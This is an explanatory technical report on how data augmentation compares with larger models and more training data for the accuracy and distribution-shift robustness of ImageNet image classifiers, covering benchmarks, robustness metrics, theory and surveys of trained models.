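# Data augmentation compared with model size and training data for accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

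## What is being compared and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label, such as "canoe" or "tabby cat", from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers can improve a classifier by training it on randomly transformed copies of its training images, which is called data augmentation. They can also give it more parameters, collect more labelled images, or spend more computation on training. Researchers have compared these methods many times and reached conflicting answers, in good part because they measured different things and held different things fixed.

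This report uses two scores throughout. Clean accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on test images gathered in the same way as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on test images that differ systematically from the training images, a difference called a distribution shift. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) explains that in most of these tests, the distribution of the images changes but the relation between an image and its correct label does not. For example, a photo of a teapot lying on its side in a bathtub is unusual, but its correct label is still "teapot".

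A shift is synthetic if someone made it by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or blur. It is natural if the images are unaltered but differ in some other way, for example because they come from another country or use another artistic style.

### What each lever changes

Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of images, and for each image the network outputs a probability for each possible label. The program then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch.

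In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained several copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 25 million parameters that is the standard test model in this field. They trained each copy on 1,281,167 photographs for 120 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 256 images. That comes to about 154 million image presentations and 600,000 parameter updates. Augmentation gives the network 120 different versions of each photograph instead of 120 identical copies, which it could memorise.

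Ordinary training minimises the average of loss(f(x), y) over the training pairs of image x and label y. Augmented training minimises the average of loss(f(t(x)), y), where t is a transformation that the program picks at random each time it uses an image. This assumes that y is still the right label for t(x), which is false if, for example, a crop removes the dog from an image labelled "dog".

Collecting more labelled images adds new image-label pairs to the training set, including dogs and streets that were not in the old one. Some researchers express the benefit of augmentation as the amount of real data that an unaugmented model would need to match the augmented one. Very large collections are usually used for pretraining, where the network trains first on the large collection and is then fine-tuned, meaning trained briefly, on the target task.

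More parameters let the network represent more complicated functions and increase the compute needed to process each image. Training compute is roughly the compute per image multiplied by the number of times images are presented during training, so it rises with model size even when the training schedule is fixed. A larger dataset increases training compute only if the schedule is also longer. "Scale" can mean parameters, training images or compute, and authors do not always specify which.

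### Kinds of augmentation

The oldest transformations are flips, which mirror the photograph left to right, and crops, which cut out a random region and resize it. These are so routine that the "unaugmented" baseline in an ImageNet paper normally includes them. Djolonga and colleagues point out that the network trains on random crops of many sizes but at test time receives a fixed crop from the centre, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. This mismatch can cause some of the apparent fragility under a shift, and a higher test resolution recovers some of the lost accuracy.

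Colour changes alter brightness, contrast or saturation and leave the geometry alone.

Mixup blends two training images and, unlike the other methods here, also blends their labels. The program draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and computes λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ for the images and λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂ for the labels. With λ = 0.7, blending a cat image with a canoe image produces an overlay of the two, labelled 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent canoe.

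Random policies choose from a list of simple operations such as rotating, shearing and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). RandAugment applies a set number of randomly chosen operations at a set strength, so the engineer has two numbers to tune. TrivialAug applies one random operation at a random strength, so there is nothing to tune. AugMix uses a similar list but runs several short sequences of operations in parallel, then averages the results with the original photograph. The final image can look strange, but the object usually remains recognisable.

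Style transfer goes further by using a separate network to repaint the photograph in the style of a painting, which keeps the outlines of objects but replaces their surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues devised this augmentation to make classifiers rely less on texture. In their view, an ordinary network identifies an elephant largely by the texture of its skin.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training photographs by passing them through a randomly damaged image-to-image network. The team used two such networks, an autoencoder (which compresses an image and reconstructs it) and a super-resolution network (which sharpens one). As a photograph passes through, the program randomly zeroes or negates some of the network's weights, or convolves or transposes the signals between layers. The resulting picture shows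 the same object with distortions that nobody designed by hand. The team made one distorted copy of the training set with each network and trained the classifier on both copies and the clean originals. The method also worked with untrained networks, so the variety seems to come largely from the random damage rather than from anything the networks had learned.

### The training sets

Nearly all the comparisons start from ImageNet-1k, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its final size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its builders searched for each class name on image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that the object was in the picture. The test labels are not public, so researchers report accuracy on the validation set and often call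 it the test set.

The builders chose those classes from a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, which holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021). Many of the classes have very few images, and experimenters often use a somewhat smaller version. JFT-300M is an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Facebook's Instagram collection has about a billion images, labelled with the users' own hashtags. These three collections are about 11, 230 and 780 times the size of ImageNet-1k, though papers tend to describe them as 10, 300 and 1,000 times its size.

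Clean accuracy on ImageNet-1k is an imprecise measure because the dataset has flaws. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimated that 15 to 21 per cent of the validation images show objects from more than one class, although only one label counts as right. They also found shifts within the dataset. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks, and 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. These flaws matter little when two classifiers differ by ten points, but they may matter when the gap is half a point, which is the size of gain that many augmentation papers report.

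### The shifted test sets

ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using the same photo-hosting site, a similar range of upload dates and the same kind of paid labellers. Every classifier still lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had overfitted them to the old test images. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original test set, so the new set is probably just a little harder.

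ImageNet-C is the standard synthetic test of robustness. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. These include Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings, embroidery, cartoons, toys and tattoos. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately reversed ImageNet's rule that annotators should accept only photographs. The renditions differ drastically from photographs in texture but mostly preserve the objects' shape.

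Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, from ordinary photographs that classifiers misclassify. They ran two ResNet-50s over a large pool of labelled web images and discarded an image if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct label more than 15 per cent confidence. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. Further filtering for variety left 1,452, from which people picked 80 by hand. Humans score about 90 per cent on the finished set, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores about 2 per cent. Because of the filtering, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores close to zero, so the set is poorly suited to measuring small improvements to that model.

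To reduce the influence of photographers' habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph household objects at home with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Some chairs lie on their backs, for example, and some teapots are in unusual rooms. Classifiers did 40 to 45 per cent worse on these photographs than on other benchmarks. Djolonga and colleagues caution that some scenes are so cluttered that it is hard to choose a single correct label.

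| Test set | Images | Classes | Kind of shift | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Natural: a fresh sample, slightly harder | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 corrupted versions | 1,000 | Synthetic: noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Natural: artistic renditions | Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) |
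| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Natural: photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet-1k | Natural: random pose, background and viewpoint | Barbu and colleagues |

### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has its own unit. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(f, s, c) for the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is then

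CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means that its errors average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7 per cent of the corrupted images wrong. Its errors range from 57 per cent of AlexNet's on brightness changes to 89 per cent on frosted-glass blur. Because each error is divided by AlexNet's, a one-point reduction in error lowers the mCE more on an easy corruption, where AlexNet makes few mistakes, than on a hard one.

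A low mCE can simply reflect high accuracy on clean images, where ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9 per cent and AlexNet 43.5 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on that measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, because corruption raises its error rate more, even though it still makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images.

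Some papers use neither unit. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, which cannot be compared directly with an mCE.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues dealt with the same confusion between being accurate and being robust in a more general way, which they applied to 204 ready-made models. Let acc₁(f) be a classifier's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Plotted against each other for many ordinary classifiers, the two fall close to a line. Let β(x) be the height of that line at clean accuracy x, that is, the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary classifier with clean accuracy x. Effective robustness is the distance above the line:

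ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

To find β, the team used only standard models, those trained on ImageNet-1k alone with no special measure for robustness. They converted each accuracy p to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. This scale stretches the region near 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. Every value of ρ therefore depends on the choice of baseline models and on the test set. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50 because of how the dataset was filtered, so the fit needs two pieces.

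Relative robustness asks a plainer question. Take a model f, apply some intervention to get f′, and subtract:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The two measures can disagree, and Taori and colleagues' own example shows how. Model A has 80 per cent clean accuracy and 75 per cent on the shifted test; model B has 90 and 76. They give no β for this imaginary pair, but the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, acc₂ = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2, can stand in for one. (It is a straight line in ordinary percentages, and none of the models behind it exceeded 83 per cent, so the value for model B is an extrapolation.)

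| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80 | 90 |
| Shifted accuracy | 75 | 76 |
| Drop | 5 | 14 |
| Expected shifted accuracy, β | 68.6 | 79.7 |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +6.4 | −3.7 |

B is one point more accurate than A on the shifted images, but A has a much smaller drop in accuracy and much higher effective robustness. Relative robustness, τ, is defined only once we know which model was derived from the other. If a team started with B and used augmentation to turn it into A, effective robustness rose by ten points, but accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly, so τ = 75 − 76 = −1. If the team started with A and enlarged it into B, τ is +1 and effective robustness fell by ten points. B is the better choice for deployment on shifted images, but A is more informative about whether a technique protects against the shift itself. Taori and colleagues hold that a useful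 intervention should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness.

The raw drop is simpler than ρ but misleading, because it varies with clean accuracy. On the same line, a classifier with 60 per cent clean accuracy should drop by 13.6 points and one with 80 per cent by 11.4, although neither is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

This choice of measure affects how augmentation compares with model size. Suppose a larger network raises clean accuracy from 76 to 80 per cent and shifted accuracy by 4.4 points, exactly as the line predicts. Its relative robustness is 4.4 points, and its effective robustness does not change. Suppose an augmentation also raises shifted accuracy by 4.4 points but leaves clean accuracy at 76 per cent. Its relative robustness and its gain in effective robustness are both 4.4 points. A paper that reports only effective robustness will conclude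 that augmentation improves robustness and size does not, while a paper that reports only shifted accuracy will conclude that they help equally.

### What a fair comparison has to settle

Whichever measure its authors choose, a comparison of these levers has to answer three questions.

Training for equal epochs does not guarantee equal compute. DeepAugment's training set is three times the size of the original, so training a network on all of it for the usual number of epochs takes three times the compute. Comparisons of dataset size have the same problem. Djolonga and colleagues cut OOD errors by 20 to 30 per cent on most of their tests when they went from 1 million pretraining images and 112,000 steps to 13 million images and 1.12 million steps, but that changes both dataset size and training length. They also trained every combination of dataset size and schedule, so readers can separate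 the two effects.

A fair comparison of augmentation methods uses the same base model. In 2020 the best ImageNet-R accuracy without extra training data was 57.8 per cent, from a model trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images (images with small distortions computed to fool the network) as augmentation. That model beat DeepAugment. But as Taori and colleagues noted, it was an EfficientNet, an architecture with higher clean accuracy than the ResNeXt used with DeepAugment, so the two scores alone cannot show how much of the lead came from the augmentation.

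Robustness scores are harder to interpret when the test images resemble the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because a network can learn to handle one kind of blur and still fail on another. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on images with altered saturation. It lost only 1 per cent accuracy when they altered the saturation of the test images, against 12 per cent for an ordinary network. On natural variation between neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 per cent and the ordinary network lost 19. Extra training data can cause the same problem. Instagram contains many drawings and cartoons, which ImageNet excludes, so a model pretrained on Instagram may do well on ImageNet-R because its training data included such pictures. Taori and colleagues asked the researchers behind the Instagram models how common these renditions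 were in the collection, but had no figure when they published.

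## Theory of what augmentation can and cannot replace

The network trained on images with altered saturation classified such images well but barely improved on video frames. This suggests that augmentation teaches a network to ignore particular changes and helps only with those changes. The mathematics supports part of this theory, but experiments with networks built to ignore a change suggest that augmentation also does something else.

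### The averaged loss

Augmented training minimises the loss averaged over the random transformations t. Computing this average exactly would require processing every possible version of every image, so the training program estimates it from one random version at a time. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that the resulting gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the averaged loss, meaning that it is correct on average though individual draws may be off. Augmentation therefore changes the function that training minimises and adds randomness to the search for the minimum.

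### Noise as a penalty on large weights

Linear regression with noisy inputs is the easiest case to work out. The model predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs, and its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)². Add independent Gaussian noise ε, with mean zero and variance s², to every input. The average loss is then

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)E[w·ε] + E[(w·ε)²] = (w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖².

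The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The last term is s² times the sum of the squared weights, because the noise in one input is independent of the noise in the others. Training on infinitely many noisy copies is therefore the same as ridge regression, which trains on the clean data with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and a target of 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) both predict the target exactly, so they have the same loss in ordinary training. With s² = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 for the first pair and 18.1 for the second, which relies on two large numbers cancelling out. The penalty also introduces some error, because the weights that minimise the total loss are about (0.476, 0.476), and they predict 0.95 instead of 1.

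*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended this to non-linear networks. Bishop expanded the network's output in powers of the noise and found an extra error term containing the output's first and second derivatives with respect to the inputs. The second derivatives drop out near the minimum, where the output is close to the average target for each input. This leaves a penalty of s²/2 times the sum of the squared first derivatives, averaged over the data. (The ½ appears because Bishop halves the squared error.) In a linear model, these derivatives are the weights. In an image classifier, the penalty discourages large changes in the output when the pixels change slightly.

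The proof assumes weak noise, plenty of data and a flexible network. It does not cover crops or rotations, because they change most of the pixels. Where it does apply, an engineer could leave out the noise and minimise the penalised loss directly, as Bishop suggested. Weak noise can replace a regulariser, but it cannot supply examples of objects missing from the training set.

### Variance and bias

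Chen and colleagues study flips, rotations and other transformations that form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them gives another transformation in the set. They exclude added noise because it always changes the distribution of the images.

Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting a model to each. Variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one another, and bias measures how far their average is from the right answer. Suppose first that the transformations leave the distribution of images and labels unchanged, as mirroring very nearly does for photographs of cats. Let f(x) be any number computed from an image, such as its loss, and let f̄(x) be the average of f over all transformed versions of x. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and

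Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_t f(t(X))].

The last term is the variation among versions of the same image, and averaging removes it. The same holds for the gradient of the loss and for any estimate computed from the data and averaged over the transformations. Averaging leaves the estimate's bias unchanged and cannot increase its variance, so it cannot increase its mean squared error.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with 100 unknown numbers arranged symmetrically, roughly like the pixels across a face, and one noisy observation of each. The raw observations had a mean squared error of about 1 per number, and averaging each with its mirror image reduced this to about one half. A second independent observation of every number would have done the same, so in this example using the symmetry fully replaces doubling the data.

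Other transformations change the distribution, and then the best parameters for the augmented images differ from the best parameters for the real ones. That difference is a bias. Ignoring some smaller terms in Chen and colleagues' formula, augmentation changes the mean squared error by about

b² − R/n,

where b is the bias, R/n is the saving in variance and n is the number of training images. The saving shrinks as the dataset grows, but the bias does not. With the made-up values R = 50 and b² = 0.001, augmentation helps below 50,000 images and hurts above that number. This gives a reason to expect unrealistic augmentations to lose their value on large datasets.

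How much the bias that augmentation adds matters in practice is unsettled. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) analyses a model that computes fixed random features of its input and trains only the weights on top. Across a broad range of realistic strengths, augmentation lowered the variance and left the bias almost unchanged; the bias rose markedly only at unrealistic strengths. The paper's explanation is that such a model cannot represent the true function even without augmentation, so a little more bias makes little difference. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which the added bias can offset the reduction in variance. Neither finding settles the question for deep image classifiers, which also learn their features.

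### Consistency and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two scores that researchers can compute for a real network. Consistency, which they call affinity, needs a network trained without the augmentation:

consistency = accuracy on augmented validation images − accuracy on the original validation images.

A score of zero means that the augmentation does not change the network's accuracy, and a score of −15 means that it lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, so it is high when the augmented images are hard to fit. High diversity alone does not show that an augmentation is useful, since images that had been erased entirely would also be hard to fit.

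Tests covered 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and 223 on ImageNet. Neither consistency nor diversity predicted clean accuracy by itself. Among augmentations of similar diversity, the more consistent ones gave higher accuracy, and among those of similar consistency, the more diverse ones generally did. Augmented images do not have to be realistic to help. Rotating half the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees scored below −15 points for consistency, yet raised accuracy more than two points above the baseline of 89.7 per cent.

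Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also applied each augmentation once, before training, so that the network trained on one altered copy of each image and never the original. Almost every augmentation then lowered accuracy, and the few gains, all from crops, were smaller than the margin of error. The benefit of augmentation therefore seems to depend on training with many versions of each image.

The harm from an unrealistic augmentation can also be temporary. Turning every training image upside down cut accuracy by almost 50 per cent, but doing so for only the first third of training left the final accuracy above the baseline. The formula above does not cover this case because it describes the minimum of a fixed loss, and here the loss changes during training.

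### What each lever should do under a shift

Chen and colleagues compared estimates on data from the same source as the training set, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images. Extending their results to shifted images requires a further argument, which could be wrong.

Augmentation should help when its transformations can reproduce or approximate the differences between the training and test images. For example, blurring the training photographs should prepare a network for blurred test photographs. Low consistency is then not a drawback if augmentation makes the training images more like the test images. But crops, flips and colour changes cannot show the back of a chair photographed from the front, or turn an ImageNet photograph of a canoe into one of a kayak.

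New images can supply missing content, such as chair backs and kayaks, if people collect them from the right places. More photographs from the same source will mostly share its biases, so they should lower the variance, as augmentation does, but do little to reduce the distribution shift.

Adding parameters lets a network fit patterns that a smaller one misses, but it supplies no new images. The better fit should raise clean accuracy, and OOD accuracy should rise with it, roughly along the trend line for ordinary models. Effective robustness should therefore stay about the same.

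The argument would be wrong if larger networks trained on the same images rose well above the line, or if extra photographs from the same source protected against blur as well as blurred training images do. It would also be wrong if augmentations helped equally whether or not their output resembled the shifted images. Researchers can measure this resemblance.

### Networks that are invariant by design

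A network is invariant to flips if it gives a photograph and its mirror image the same answer. If augmentation only taught invariance, a network with the invariance built in should do at least as well as one trained with augmentation, because it doesn't have to learn the invariance. Chen and colleagues' theory supports this, showing that augmentation cannot always match the efficiency of imposing a symmetry exactly.

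Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on subsets of CINIC-10, a dataset of about 200,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They also built three kinds of flip-invariant network with the same number of base parameters. The first averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image, in both training and testing. The second converted both versions to the same standard version before processing them, and the third had mathematical constraints on its filters.

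All three invariant networks beat an ordinary network trained without flips, so invariance helps. But an ordinary network trained with random flips beat all three on small and medium-sized training sets, and the invariant networks caught up only as the training set grew. The team converted the benefits of invariance and augmentation into equivalent numbers of extra real images and found that they scaled in opposite ways.

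Invariance alone cannot explain this result. The network that averaged its predictions is an especially useful comparison because it was the same ResNet-18, processed both versions of every image, and mainly lacked the randomness.

In a second experiment, Geiping and colleagues tested transformations unrelated to the task. They took one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, rotated it to many angles, and trained a network to recognise which image had been rotated. Rotation can't produce a flipped or cropped picture, but training with flips and crops still helped, and crops, which can generate many more distinct views than flips, helped a great deal. They also helped when the test images were rotations of CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had never seen.

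This counts against a strict version of the argument about shifts, because the augmentation helped without producing the images in the test. However, the task is very artificial, and irrelevant transformations can be harmful. In the same paper, flips lowered accuracy on handwritten digits and letters, where a mirrored character may look like a different one.

*SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation with affine transformations, such as rotation and scaling, raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. A network is equivariant if its internal signals change predictably when the image changes, for example by shifting when the object shifts. The networks tolerated the transformations better and also kept more information about geometry, which complicates the idea that augmentation simply makes a network discard information.

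Augmentation does not guarantee exact equivariance. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) builds on a proof that, under certain conditions on the architecture, a network that starts equivariant stays equivariant during augmented training. An ordinary network starts from random parameters, so the proof does not show that it ever becomes equivariant. The paper adds a regulariser that makes the equivariant networks an attractor, so training moves nearby networks towards them.

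Researchers still disagree about whether equivariant models, which have symmetries built in, scale better than models trained with augmentation. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites one report that dropping built-in rotational symmetry makes models considerably easier to scale, and another that equivariant models beat augmented ones at every compute budget tested. The review covers equivariant networks in general, so these findings may not hold for photographs.

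### Gradient noise and flat minima

Geiping and colleagues suspected that the missing ingredient was randomness during training. They froze a ResNet-18 every ten epochs and measured how much its gradient varied from one batch of 128 images to the next. Without augmentation the gradient was noisier at first, but the noise soon died away as the network overfitted its training images. With random augmentation the noise persisted, because the network kept meeting new versions. (Chen and colleagues' result is about a different variance, the one between training sets, so the two findings do not conflict.)

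Many researchers think that noisy gradients steer training towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and that networks in flat minima do better on new images. To measure flatness, the team moved the trained parameters in random directions until the loss on unaugmented images reached 1.0, and recorded the average distance moved. A larger distance means a flatter minimum.

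They also varied the amount of randomness while keeping the same transformations. In some runs they limited the network to four fixed versions of each image, and in others they put several versions of an image into the same batch, which averages out part of the noise. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

| How the network saw the augmented images | Flips and crops: gradient noise | Flips and crops: flatness | TrivialAug, flips and crops: gradient noise | TrivialAug, flips and crops: flatness |
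|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random versions | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| New random versions, several per batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed versions | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed versions, all in one batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Without augmentation, the gradient noise was 13.2 and the flatness 11.4. Noise and flatness are almost perfectly correlated in the table, and both depend heavily on how the transformed images are presented to the network. Unaugmented networks also became flatter as the training set grew, but strong augmentation reached the same flatness with far fewer images. In this respect, augmentation can replace real data even if the transformed images don't resemble it, which would explain why irrelevant crops help.

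The link from flatness to accuracy is weaker. When the team repeated the measurements with the compact network MobileNetV2 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the noise was 46.4 and the flatness 7.8 both with and without flips and crops. TrivialAug was also an exception, because it kept networks flat at every dataset size but their flatness did not correspond to its benefit. Geiping and colleagues suggest that these networks may be "artificially" flat.

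The theory also does not easily explain a result on CINIC-10, where four fixed versions of each image, made with flips and crops, gave most of the accuracy benefit of unlimited random versions. In the table, the same treatment made the network slightly less flat than no augmentation did, so at least part of the benefit must come from the extra versions themselves.

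## Surveys of models already trained

If the argument about shifts is right, extra parameters should move a network along the trend line, and augmentation or extra images should lift it above the line only when they bring the training images closer to the test images. The easiest way to check is to download trained models and test them. Taori and colleagues did this in 2020 with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions.

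The paper describes three groups of models: 78 standard models, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k. These counts add up to 194, but the appendix assigns all 204 models to a group, so at least one count is too low. The robustness group includes adversarially trained networks, networks with modified architectures, and networks trained with mixup, AugMix, style transfer or DeepAugment. However, networks trained with RandAugment, or with AutoAugment, a similar policy found by automated search, count as standard. The trend line is therefore fitted partly to augmented models, which makes it harder for augmentations of that kind to show any effective robustness.

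The natural tests were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues scored each network twice on each video set. The first score counted whether the network classified one "anchor" frame per video correctly. The second gave credit only if the network was also right on every similar frame nearby, up to 20. The trend line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00, where r² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust anchor frames.

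### Augmented models under synthetic and natural shift

These are some of the survey's results for ResNets. The corrupted accuracy is an average over all the corruptions tested, and the last column is effective robustness in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 77.5 | 48.2 | −0.5 |
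| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |

On corrupted images, augmentation helps much more than a larger network. DeepAugment and AugMix together add almost 17 points to ResNet-50, while tripling the number of layers adds about six. On ImageNetV2, the augmented networks stay within a point of the line. DeepAugment looks 1.5 points better than the plain ResNet-50, but two other plain ResNet-50s in the survey scored −0.4 and −0.6, so part of that gap is ordinary variation between training runs.

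Among the non-standard models in the whole collection, effective robustness to corruptions also correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and almost not at all with effective robustness on ObjectNet (−0.01). This is consistent with augmentation helping mainly with the changes it imitates. Noise and distorted textures do not resemble the changes in ImageNetV2, a new sample of web photographs, or in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back.

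The video frames are a partial exception. Their correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52, and some simple augmentations improved both effective and relative robustness on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3; training with Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. These augmentations may have helped because video frames are often compressed and grainy, but that would not explain why training on greyscale images also helped (6.9 and 1.8). The gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural tests, and of the four, YTBB-Robust has the results that fit their trend line least closely.

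Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. When networks had to classify every nearby frame of ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly, the adversarially trained ones had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy fell less between the two tests mostly because it was already low on the first.

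ImageNet-R is the main natural test on which augmentation did well. A ResNeXt trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues based a rebuttal on this test.

### Models trained on more data

Among networks at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the clearest gains on ImageNetV2 came from extra training data. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. The best-known models trained on Instagram images reached about 1.5, and Noisy Student, an EfficientNet that used JFT-300M, reached 1.1. These gains are small for so much data. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 that the trend line predicts for a network of its clean accuracy.

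More training data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M scored −0.23. Five networks from Google's BiT family, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored between −0.3 and −1.4, while an older and much less accurate network trained on the same dataset scored +1.8.

To study the effect of dataset size directly, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet-1k, from 1/2 to 1/32 (about 40,000 photographs). Accuracy fell with each cut, but every network stayed on the ImageNetV2 line. They then trained networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested them all on the 125 classes they had in common. This also changed accuracy without changing effective robustness.

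This supports the view that adding photographs from the same source reduces variance but does little about distribution shift. It does not explain why some of the very large collections helped. Taori and colleagues suggest that those collections may have more varied or better labels. They also point out that robustness might start to improve only once a dataset is large enough to nearly saturate clean accuracy, and none of their subsets was larger than ImageNet-1k.

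### Several changes in one model

Noisy Student's 1.1 points are hard to attribute to a single cause. The method ignores the JFT images' own labels and uses a trained network to label them instead. A student network of at least the same size then learns from those images and from ImageNet, with strong augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The final student was also far larger than the usual EfficientNets. The gain could come from the size, the images, the augmentation or the combination, and the survey includes no versions with just one of these removed.

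Some of the other models do come in near-matched pairs. Google released EfficientNets in a series of sizes, each with and without AutoAugment, and the survey's appendix gives their scores:

| Size | Clean, plain | Clean, AutoAugment | Corrupted, plain | Corrupted, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| B2 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| B3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 53.3 | 55.5 |
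| B4 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
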